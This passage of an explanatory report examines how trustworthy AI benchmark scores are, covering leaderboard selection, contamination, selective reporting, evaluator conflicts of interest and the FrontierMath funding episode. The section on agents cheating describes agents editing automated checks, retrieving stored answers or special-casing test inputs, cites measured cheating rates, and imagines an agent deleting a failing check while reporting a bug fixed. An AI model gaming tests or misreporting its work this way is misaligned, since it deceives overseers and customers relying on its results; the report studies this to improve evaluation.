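The large companies also received more data from the site, which they could use to train later models. OpenAI's models appeared in an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google's in 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on a mixture that included Arena data, and its win rate against a competitor rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from Arena questions. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, didn't improve. Narrow test preparation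 had a similar effect in American schools.

Arena replied that any developer could ask for private tests, and that it wasn't unfair for some to ask more often. It argued that a developer choosing its top-scoring variant is mostly choosing the one people like best, not one that scored well by luck. It also objected that an AI judge, not human voters, had decided the win rates in the training experiment. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

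Arena is right that luck should fade as people cast new votes after a release, but those votes don't remove the advantage Meta gained by testing 27 variants on voters beforehand. The ranking is still a reasonable measure of what Arena's visitors like, but anyone who reads it as a measure of general ability will overrate the model Meta tuned to please those visitors.

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised second place on Arena for Llama 4 Maverick. Meta disclosed in the small print that the score belonged to an experimental chat version, not the one people could download. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Arena said that Meta should have made the difference between the versions clearer. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained the models on test questions.

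After leaving Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun told an interviewer that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (Branford and Kraft, 2026, *The Benchmark Trap*). LeCun hadn't led the team that built Llama 4, so this isn't a confession by the people responsible. If his account is right, each score could have been genuine, but customers couldn't have obtained a single model that achieved all of them.

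### Why OpenAI dropped its own benchmark

SWE-bench Verified deteriorated without any such trick. OpenAI paid software engineers to check the benchmark's 500 tasks before releasing it in August 2024. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gave faulty tests and contamination as the reasons for abandoning it.

OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every task correctly but couldn't guess these unstated requirements would score only about 84%, and the best models had already reached about 80%.

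The contamination made this worse. For some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original programmer's solution or other details they shouldn't have known. A model that has memorized the required function name can pass a faulty test that a better programmer would fail. So near the top of the scale, a higher score could partly reflect how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

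This can happen without any dishonesty by the developer. The tasks came from public software projects, so a company that collects training data from the internet will pick up some of them unless it works hard to keep them out. The audit is more believable because OpenAI's own model was among those affected, but it doesn't show how many points contamination added to any model's score.

Older benchmarks had the same problem. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 correctly filled in hidden MMLU answers 57% of the time, much more often than expected by chance.

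### What launch announcements leave out

A developer can also mislead readers by choosing which scores to publish. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected all 231 benchmarks mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model.

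Suppose two equally good models are tested on the same 20 benchmarks, and each wins ten. If each developer publishes only its model's ten wins, both can truthfully show their own model leading in every row of a table. A reader would need to see the omitted results to know that the models were equal.

Baack and colleagues couldn't see which results developers had left out, so their figures don't show how often developers omit results. A benchmark may also appear only once because it is new, or because it tests something that only one model does. Still, a buyer comparing models from different developers can use only a few of the 231 benchmarks. Ten of the 15 most popular ones involve mathematics, so even those give a lopsided picture. Developers also described the same benchmark as a test of different abilities, depending on what they wanted to say about their model.

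Two developers that report scores on the same benchmark may have run it differently. Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task, could move a SWE-bench Verified score by 11 to 15 points, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. That is far more than the usual gap between leading models.

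In September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all launched models within a week. In the published coding scores, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was ahead of GPT-6, with Claude Fable 5.1 far behind. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) called this ranking obviously too simple, because the companies disclosed so little about their scaffolds, instructions and tools. A developer that searches for the best scaffold for its own model may be showing customers what the model can really do. But if it tests competitors' models with a standard scaffold, its lead may come from the extra effort it put into its own.

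### When the AI agent cheats

An agent can also inflate its own score during the test, even if nobody at the company wants it to. Developers often train agents by rewarding work that passes automatic checks. An agent can earn that reward by doing the job, but also by editing the checks, finding a stored answer or writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, began to publish cheating rates in December 2026. Its tracker covers 25 scenarios.

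| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The two Google models' rates are nearly 55 points apart, so models from the same company can behave very differently. The rates come from scenarios that Gray Swan designed, and an ordinary benchmark may offer fewer chances to cheat or may guard against cheating better. We therefore can't use these rates to work out what share of any published score came from cheating.

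Even a modest rate of cheating could matter if the evaluator didn't notice it. An agent that honestly solves 33 of 66 tasks and gets away with cheating on a tenth of the rest would pass about three extra tasks and score 55% instead of 50%. An equally capable agent that never cheated would score lower. Keeping the grading in a separate environment, as the Terminal-Bench team does, blocks some ways of cheating, and evaluators can read the records of suspicious runs.

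Cheating by an agent and selection by a developer also affect customers differently. A developer that publishes only its best result misleads buyers about a model that may otherwise work well. But an agent that cheats on a test may also cheat on the job, for example by deleting a failing check from a company's software and reporting the bug as fixed.

### Do the scores survive a rerun?

If developers often publish their luckiest results, their scores should fall when somebody else runs the same test. Epoch AI checked this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. For the best model it had tested from each of eight developers, it compared the developer's published score with the score from its own test.

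| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that developers rarely exaggerate these scores systematically. Excluding the Mistral figure, which came from an outside evaluator the company had endorsed, the published scores were higher for six of the remaining seven models, and by an average of 1.1 points across all seven. If published scores were equally likely to be higher or lower, at least six of the seven would be higher about one time in 16. The pattern could reflect a slight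 selection effect, a small difference in settings, or chance.

Epoch AI's test could easily miss a small exaggeration. Given its margins of error, a published score had to be roughly four to six points too high before the difference counted as significant. Those margins are about as large as they would be if the two scores came from different sets of 198 questions, but both came from the same set. The margins therefore include some luck that the two scores shared, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

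A rerun also can't reveal contamination. If a model has memorised 20 of the answers, it will probably reproduce them in Epoch AI's run as well as its developer's, so the two inflated scores will match.

When a rerun disagrees with a developer's reported score, the cause may be different test settings rather than selection. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings but couldn't identify which ones, because developers often don't publish them. In a later experiment, Epoch AI varied the instructions and the randomness setting for one of OpenAI's open-weight models. The model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the test is so short that this spread could have been chance.

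The evidence for the prediction about best-of-several results is mixed. Llama 4's fall from second to 32nd on Arena fits it, although Meta had also swapped one version of the model for another. On GPQA Diamond, the typical fall was about a point, but developers have less to gain from an exaggerated score on a test like this because anyone can download the questions and check. If the prediction is right, scores should also fall furthest for the developers that made the most attempts, but hardly any publish that number. Meta, which is known to have made many attempts on Arena, had the largest fall on GPQA Diamond, but that fall of 2.8 points was only one standard error, so it is weak evidence.

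### One scale for every benchmark

Checking scores one benchmark at a time is slow, and few models have taken all the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on a common scale. Their equation is:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference between them into a score between 0% and 100%, along an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope, α, is how quickly scores rise as models improve, and it is higher when the benchmark's questions are closer to each other in difficulty.

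In the published estimates, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would score 23% and GPT-5 88%. On a harder one, with a difficulty of 3 and the same slope, they would score 1% and 26%. The same difference in capability would produce a gap of 65 points on the first benchmark and 25 on the second.

A computer searches for the capability and difficulty values that best reproduce all the known scores. Models tested on several benchmarks allow the difficulty of those benchmarks to be compared. If the same models score 80% on one test and 30% on another, the second must be harder. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation accounted for about 81% of the variation between models on average.

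A single number predicts much of a model's performance across benchmarks, which is some reassurance about gaming. If each developer had inflated its scores on a different handful of benchmarks, a model's results on one benchmark would be a poor guide to its results on the rest. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did unusually well on GeoBench. The equation can't show whether Anthropic improved its models' programming in general or only their performance on SWE-bench.

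Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of these estimates as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index now uses 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. On this index, it was 24 points ahead of GPT-5, compared with GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

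Some of the scores come from developers, who may report only good ones. Epoch AI tries to offset this with its own tests and independent leaderboards, which publish bad results as well as good. Epoch AI acknowledges that a developer could still raise a model's index score by optimising for the benchmarks in the index.

Epoch AI has also looked for such optimisation by comparing results on the benchmarks that developers report with results on those they don't. A developer that trains for the benchmarks it reports should do better on them than its other results would predict. Epoch AI found no significant sign of this.

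The comparison can detect training for a benchmark only when some developers do it more than others. If every developer trains for the same famous benchmark and gains ten points on it, fitting the equation will produce a lower D, as if the benchmark were easier than it really is, and no model will look unusual. Developers may also train for well-known benchmarks that they end up not reporting, which would raise scores in both groups. And a result that isn't statistically significant may not rule out an effect of a few points.

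An experiment on a much less serious test also found no sign of gaming. The programmer Simon Willison asks every major new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and the results are so popular that people suspected companies of training for the test. Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, asked seven leading models for 1,008 drawings of eight animals on six vehicles and had an AI model judge them. The pelicans on bicycles were no better than expected from the other combinations. This is a neat way to detect narrow preparation, though the pelican test is unlikely to affect sales.

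### The order holds up better than the distances

The theory of gaming also predicts that rankings of models will stay reliable longer than their scores. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, author of a new book on benchmarks, uses a similar idea to explain why benchmarks have been so useful despite their faults. Quanta Magazine quotes him calling them "the mistake that made machine learning". In his view, a benchmark's main value to researchers is its ranking of models, and its exact scores are much less dependable.

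In 2019, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected a new set of test images for ImageNet by closely following the original method. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images, but they stayed in almost the same order, so years of competition on one test set hadn't misled researchers about which methods were better.

Language models are a harder case, since their developers choose the training data and some may include far more test material than others. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compares how models answer original test questions and reworded versions of them. A model that understands the subject should do about equally well on both, while one that has memorised the test should do worse on the reworded questions.

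They first tried the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions. Using the original wording instead of a reworded version raised these models' scores by an average of 18.7 percentage points more than it raised a clean model's. Models trained only on legitimate practice questions gained nothing. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, one of the contaminated models fell 10 places in the ranking when the questions were reworded, and another fell 17.

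A comparison of 47 public models on four benchmarks produced two rankings with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places between them. The typical model showed no sign of an unfair advantage. The largest advantage was 16 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K. In a simulation, the order changed little until contamination gave half the models an advantage of about that size on half the questions.

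The method misses models that have memorised the reworded questions. To cover that case, Xiao and Cheng also used newly written questions, and the correlation was still 0.972. A bigger limitation is that the benchmarks are old, as are the public models, which belong to families such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5. Companies have far more money at stake in scores now than they did when those models were released.

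A correlation of 0.997 is also limited reassurance for anyone choosing between the best models, because their order can still be wrong. With 47 models, completely reversing the order of the top five would still leave a correlation of 0.998. Most of the agreement comes from easy comparisons, such as a large new model against a small old one. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 166 on Epoch AI's index, and two other models shared first place, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. When scores are that close, a couple of points of inflation could decide the order.

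The choice of questions can also change how models rank. Wohnig and colleagues criticise Humanity's Last Exam for keeping only questions that five chosen models had failed. In a simplified case, six equally capable models can each answer a different half of a large pool of questions. If the benchmark's makers discard every question that any of the first five gets right, those five will score zero on the exam, but the sixth may still score 50%. The real effect would be smaller because models tend to fail the same questions. It also matters less as new models replace the original five.

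### A price index that depends on the distances

For some purposes, ranking models in the right order isn't enough. Zhu (2026) used benchmark scores in *The Price of Intelligence* to measure how fast AI is getting cheaper. Statisticians usually follow the price of the same product over time, but AI companies rarely cut the price of an existing model by much and instead release a better one at a similar price. Measured in the usual way, the price of using AI models fell by about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. After Zhu adjusted for the rise in capability, it fell by about 40% a year.

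To make that adjustment, Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a capability scale much like Epoch AI's. Ten older benchmarks linked the early models to the recent ones. Of the nine that Zhu could check for signs of contamination, six behaved differently for models of similar capability released in different years. Contamination would produce this pattern, but other differences between models from different years might too.

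Removing the six suspect benchmarks left the models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.998. Its effect on the price index was much larger. Zhu wasn't sure how best to allow for errors in the capability estimates and so reported three methods:

| Method | Yearly fall in price, all ten benchmarks | Yearly fall without the suspect six |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen in advance | 40% | 29% |
| Statistical correction for error | 53% | 30% |
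| Estimates taken at face value | 59% | 32% |

Removing the six slowed the fall by 0.40 a year with the statistical correction and by 0.51 without it, in the logarithmic units that economists use for price indices. The change was 0.17 with the method Zhu had chosen in advance, and the margin of error included no change.

An index can change this much without changing the ranking because a ranking doesn't show the gaps between scores. Suppose three models score 50, 60 and 90 on one scale, and 50, 80 and 90 on another. The order is the same, but the middle model is close to the weakest on the first scale and close to the best on the second. The two scales will therefore give different answers about how much a given amount of extra capability costs.

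Something like this happened in Zhu's data. Taking the estimates at face value, a model one standard deviation more capable than another typically cost about 2.7 times as much when all ten benchmarks were used, and about 1.6 times as much without the six. The models on sale had become more capable by about the same amount in both cases, but the index put a lower value on that improvement when the six were left out.

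Zhu selected the six benchmarks after testing them, so the change in the index can't confirm that they were contaminated. The change does show how much a result can depend on a few old tests. Economists have already proposed using benchmark scores to adjust official software prices. The models' developers supplied 40% of the scores on the ten linking benchmarks, compared with 19% on the others.

The evidence on rank order therefore supports the prediction, within limits. Rankings of models that are far apart have held up in every check so far. This is much less useful to buyers choosing between two leading models, and would be to a regulator that used a fixed score as a threshold. If contamination adds five points to every model's score, the order stays the same, but a model that would otherwise score 57% passes a 60% threshold.

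### Worn out, or simply solved?

When every leading model scores above 90%, the models have sometimes learned to solve the problems, though critics often suspect that the answers have leaked. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, consists of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI model had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

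OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, so people had some reason to be suspicious of the scores. But by then AI models were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and no training data could have contained those answers. The benchmark stopped being useful because the models had become too capable for it to measure.

SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, stopped being a useful measure partly because of faulty tests and leaked solutions. Readers might not be able to tell from the rising scores alone which of the two benchmarks had these problems. Inspecting individual questions, as OpenAI did in its audit, helps identify such problems, as does testing models on new questions.

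*When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examined 60 benchmarks that major developers had used and found that nearly half were saturated. Those with private questions had saturated as fast as those with public ones, which suggests that leaked answers are not the main reason benchmarks saturate. Benchmarks written by experts lasted longer than those that relied on crowds of contributors.

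This suggests that most benchmarks saturate because models improve, more than because they memorise answers. It doesn't show that keeping questions private is useless. A private test protects against training on its exact questions, but not against training on the same type of question. Benchmark makers may also be more likely to hide questions when they expect developers to train on them, which would make private tests look less effective than they are. And a private test that saturates in a year may have given accurate scores until then, while a leaked one may have been misleading for months.

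An accurate score still has to measure something that people care about. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks. More than half used a disputed definition of the ability they were meant to test or didn't define it, and slightly fewer than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. Epoch AI has begun to grade benchmarks. In the eight reviews it announced in October 2026, it marked one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and didn't have enough information to judge the other four.

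Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that they couldn't yet do the jobs. It reported on newer models the following month. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of the six met the standard it expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on its own index.

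## Who pays for AI evaluations, and does it affect the results?

Epoch AI, which found that developers rarely exaggerate their scores on GPQA Diamond, has done paid work for several developers. Arena and Artificial Analysis offer services to companies whose models they rank. Some other firms run benchmarks but earn far more by selling training data.

An evaluator has a conflict of interest if it can gain by pleasing a company it evaluates. Its results are biased if they systematically differ from what a disinterested evaluator would report. Conflicts are easy to document, often from the evaluators' own websites, but they don't prove bias, which is much harder to show.

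| Evaluator | Main sources of money | What AI developers buy from it or give it |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Customers and investors | Buy private evaluations based on users' votes |
| Artificial Analysis | Subscribers, other customers and investors | Can buy private benchmarking and help with launches |
| METR | Donors | Give free use of their models |
| Epoch AI | Donors, plus some paid research | Buy benchmarks, evaluations and audits |
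| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Give access to models |
| Scale AI and Mercor | AI developers and investors | Buy training data |

### Companies that run leaderboards

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It now supports itself by selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies, according to its *FAQ*. *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* (Roof and Drew) lists OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the customers. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the evaluation service's annualized revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026. Arena had launched the service eight months earlier, according to Sacra's investment research note *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*.

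Some of Arena's owners also have shares in companies it ranks. Khosla Ventures and Lightspeed Venture Partners led a funding round in October that valued Arena at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed has invested in Anthropic. LMArena announced that Andreessen Horowitz, another OpenAI investor, had joined the previous round.

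Arena hides the models' names, so voters can't favour its customers. When LMArena launched the paid service, it also promised to evaluate every released model by the same method, regardless of commercial interest.

Developers have much more control before a release. Under the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer can test several variants anonymously and withdraw any of them. Arena gives the results only to the developer, along with test conversations that can help it improve the model. Once Arena starts testing a released model, the developer can't stop the test or keep the score secret. A developer that wants a public score shortly before a general release must confirm in writing that the tested model and the released model are identical, unlike Meta's two versions of Llama 4 Maverick.

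*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, shows that a leaderboard can favour large companies without charging them. The paper was published before Arena began to sell evaluations, so it can't show how payment affects results.

Artificial Analysis can earn money from both the people who use its data and AI developers. Users can subscribe for $417 a month, according to its *Access the world's leading insights on AI*. This resembles an investor-pays arrangement, but Artificial Analysis also offers developers private benchmarking and "launch support". The backers listed on its website include Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who both joined Meta in 2025, and Adam D'Angelo, who joined OpenAI's board in 2018.

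Companies can also help design a test. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index of how well models find and fix security flaws, IBM and Nvidia, which both release their own language models, advised on its scope and method. Two other companies, Collinear AI and Vercel, each supplied a private test, and a Berkeley research group made the third. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, is another of Artificial Analysis' backers. These companies know what security teams need, so their help may make the tests more realistic, but it also gives them some influence over what counts as a good model.

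Outsiders can't check much of Artificial Analysis' main ranking, the Intelligence Index. Private tests make up 60% of it, according to the weights in the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Readers have to trust that the company treats its customers like everyone else on these tests.

### Non-profits and governments

METR, a non-profit, estimates the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. It takes no money from AI companies. Donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. But AI companies let METR use their models extensively for free. Without this, METR would have to pay for access or run fewer tests.

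In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder Elizabeth Barnes gave free access as one reason METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At the time, METR was also willing to take donations from AI companies' employees, other than senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half its funding. It has since stopped accepting donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It also promises that if it can't resolve a conflict, it will disclose it in the report concerned.

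An evaluator that refuses AI developers' money still needs their cooperation. METR's *Why donate?* describes a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The study looked at the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, and METR couldn't have studied those agents properly without the companies' cooperation.

Epoch AI is funded by donations and paid work. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, has given it about $48 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI also lists projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and says it charges at least as much as industry consultants and spends any profit on its mission. Before accepting a project, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It publishes the amounts of most large donations but not its contract prices, so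 readers can't tell how much of its income comes from developers. It also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares, as part of a diversified portfolio.

Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They don't have to win business from developers, but they do need developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. The EU's AI Office has hired METR and Epoch AI for technical help.

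Governments have interests of their own. The American centre that ranked DeepSeek's models behind the best American ones is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. Other rankings at the time also put American models ahead, so the centre's conclusion isn't evidence of bias.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant access to confidential information through individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. A developer can therefore strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether the results are published. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research. They know how such contracts work, but their organisations could also gain from the audits the paper recommends.

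This influence could mislead the public even if every evaluator were honest. Suppose evaluators test ten models and three do badly. If developers keep two of the bad results secret, the public will see one bad result out of eight.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems written by expert mathematicians. The best models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%. Epoch AI disclosed only after that that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. According to Branford and Kraft, the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until the o3 announcement. OpenAI's promise not to train the model on the problems was only verbal.

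Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for Epoch AI didn't know that OpenAI was paying for their work. In January 2025, Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with them. It explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see most of the problems and solutions.

This access could have helped OpenAI even if it kept its promise. Its researchers could have learned which areas of mathematics the benchmark covered and tested different versions of a model on it before a launch. Competitors had seen only a few sample problems.

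In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public release of o3, which solved only about 10% of the problems. The lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI had trained on the problems, because the released model differed from the one in the December announcement, OpenAI had probably used more computing power for its own test, and Epoch AI used a newer set of problems.

Epoch AI then set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. For the harder Tier 4, it gave OpenAI access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions but withheld the other 20. When Epoch AI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, the model solved five of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and ten of the 20 it couldn't.

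A model that had memorised the answers should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see than on the hidden ones. The result is therefore good evidence against memorisation here, although the hidden problems may have been easier. It doesn't rule out a more general advantage from knowing what kind of problem to expect, because that would help with the hidden problems too.

Epoch AI now commits to disclosing any sponsorship by AI companies and any agreement that gives them access to data. OpenAI has continued to pay for work on the FrontierMath benchmark. Its 2026 projects with Epoch AI were an audit of the benchmark's data and a tool for checking answers to a related set of unsolved problems.

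### Firms that sell training data

A firm that sells training data has a financial reason to publish a benchmark, since developers whose models do badly on it may buy data to improve them. Sacra puts Mercor's annual revenue at about $2 billion and Scale AI's at $1.5 billion, many times what Arena earns.

In TMTPost's Chinese-language interview *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, Yunzhong He of Scale AI, who researches both training and evaluation, acknowledged that the data which improves an ability is closely related to how leaderboards test it. He said that finding a balance was difficult, since a firm that mass-produced data resembling a leaderboard's questions might only be helping models score higher. Yiyou Sun, a Berkeley researcher in the same interview, was less worried about developers chasing scores, as long as the tasks are useful in themselves. Sun argued that coding benchmarks had helped coding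 models improve quickly.

Mercor makes AI benchmarks, and its study *A benchmark map of the US economy* suggests that many more are needed. The study concludes that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no benchmark coverage. It includes only 29 benchmarks, and Mercor warns that leaving others out makes coverage look lower than it is. Mercor required outside benchmarks to have at least 25 public tasks, but included its own private benchmarks because it could read the questions.

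Independent leaderboards also use data sellers' tests. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) added GDP.pdf, the data seller Surge's test of reading long documents, to its Intelligence Index. GDP.pdf now counts for 5% of the index. Scale AI helped make HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam that counts for another 10%. Snorkel AI, which also sells training data, hosts a Terminal-Bench leaderboard.

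Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, explain how a company that sells training data and runs a private leaderboard could favour its customers. It might deliberately choose questions that suit their models. It could also favour them by accident, because its test questions may resemble those in the data it sells. If the same experts write the training answers and judge the test, they may also prefer models that have learned to answer as they do.

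Bansal and Maini simulated this last possibility, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of the experts at two rival data sellers. Each model answered the same 10,000 questions, and the researchers trained one copy of a smaller model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two copies' answers to 805 new questions. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers 50.7% of the time, and Claude preferred that same copy 39.1% of the time.

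Changing the judge turned a near tie into a clear win for the other copy. Bansal and Maini calculate a bias of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, but both figures come from the same difference of 93 votes, divided by different totals. The experiment can't show how much each judge contributed to the bias. If the copy trained on Claude's answers was better, Claude may have judged fairly while GPT-4o was biased.

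The simulation had no paying customers, and AI models took the place of human experts. It shows how bias could arise without dishonesty, but it doesn't show that this has happened on a real leaderboard. Bansal and Maini say they don't see the effect in Scale AI's rankings. Maini himself has a tie to DatologyAI, a company that helps developers choose their training data.

### Humanity's Last Exam and Meta

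Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. That June, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in a deal that valued the company at $29 billion, and Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI development at Meta. Meta now reports its own models' scores on the exam.

Meta can't have influenced the original public questions through the deal, because the exam's makers had already finalized them. Anyone can also download those questions and check Meta's scores on them. These assurances don't cover HLE-Diamond, which came out later, or the exam's private questions. Still, there is no public evidence that Meta saw private questions or that anyone chose questions to suit its models.

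Scale AI's other customers took the conflict seriously. OpenAI wound down its work with the company after the deal, and Google reportedly planned to do the same. They were more immediately worried about Meta learning what data they were buying than about exam scores.

Like Meta, xAI has a connection to the exam. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, has advised the company, which has also advertised its models' scores on the exam.

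### Research about benchmarks

Some research on whether benchmarks can be trusted has similar ties. Ho and colleagues disclose that Google DeepMind funded their study, which introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that two of the five authors worked at the company. The results don't obviously favour Google. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest score among the notable models they listed, and one of Google's models did worse on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted. Ho and colleagues also published their code, so sceptics can rerun the analysis.

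The tie is closer in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. Mark Esposito and Zhang used pay data from micro1, where Esposito is chief economist, to argue that skilled evaluators are scarce. Their argument could still be right, but it would be more convincing with data from a company with nothing to gain from it.

### Has payment changed any scores?

No published study appears to show that a developer's payment changed an AI model's score. A good test could follow the bond studies, which compared ratings before and after Standard & Poor's began to charge borrowers.

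Arena offers the best opportunity to test whether payment affects results, because it began selling evaluations in late 2025. A researcher could predict each model's Arena score from its results on other benchmarks, then subtract the prediction from the actual score. If payment raised scores, this difference should have increased for developers that became customers, compared with those that didn't.

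If the gap has a standard deviation of 20 points, such a study would need about 125 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point advantage for customers. The models would be split equally between customers and non-customers, and between the periods before and after the change. Detecting a 10-point advantage would take about 500 models, more than twice as many as Singh and colleagues studied.

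Arena's customers could gain an advantage in its ranking without any favouritism, because the evaluations they buy help them learn what voters like. A researcher could test whether this information or favouritism explains any advantage by comparing customers with developers that received the same information for free.

An experiment would give a clearer answer. A developer could enter identical copies of a model under different names, some through the paid service and some for free. The experiment would need many copies, because two identical ones have finished 17 points apart by chance. For tests with human graders, a researcher could show the graders the same answers and tell only some of them that the answers came from a customer's model.

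These comparisons would miss any effect of payment on which results become public. To measure that effect, researchers would need a register of evaluations, which developers had to sign before seeing the results. They could then check whether bad results from paid evaluators went unpublished more often than bad results from unpaid evaluators.

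## Where does the comparison with credit ratings fail?

Researchers could show that some credit ratings were too generous by checking which borrowers later defaulted. AI models have no comparable event that would show whether a benchmark score was right. This makes benchmarks harder to trust than credit ratings, though other differences favour benchmarks.

### Checking a score against what happened next

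For benchmarks, the nearest equivalent to a record of defaults would be a record of how well models with different scores did at paid work.

Such a record would in one way be easier to build for AI agents than for borrowers. On average, 0.28% of BBB borrowers defaulted within a year, so a researcher would have to follow about 360 of them for a year to expect one default. A company that uses an AI agent to process insurance claims could find many of the agent's mistakes within weeks, but it seldom has a reason to publish what it finds.

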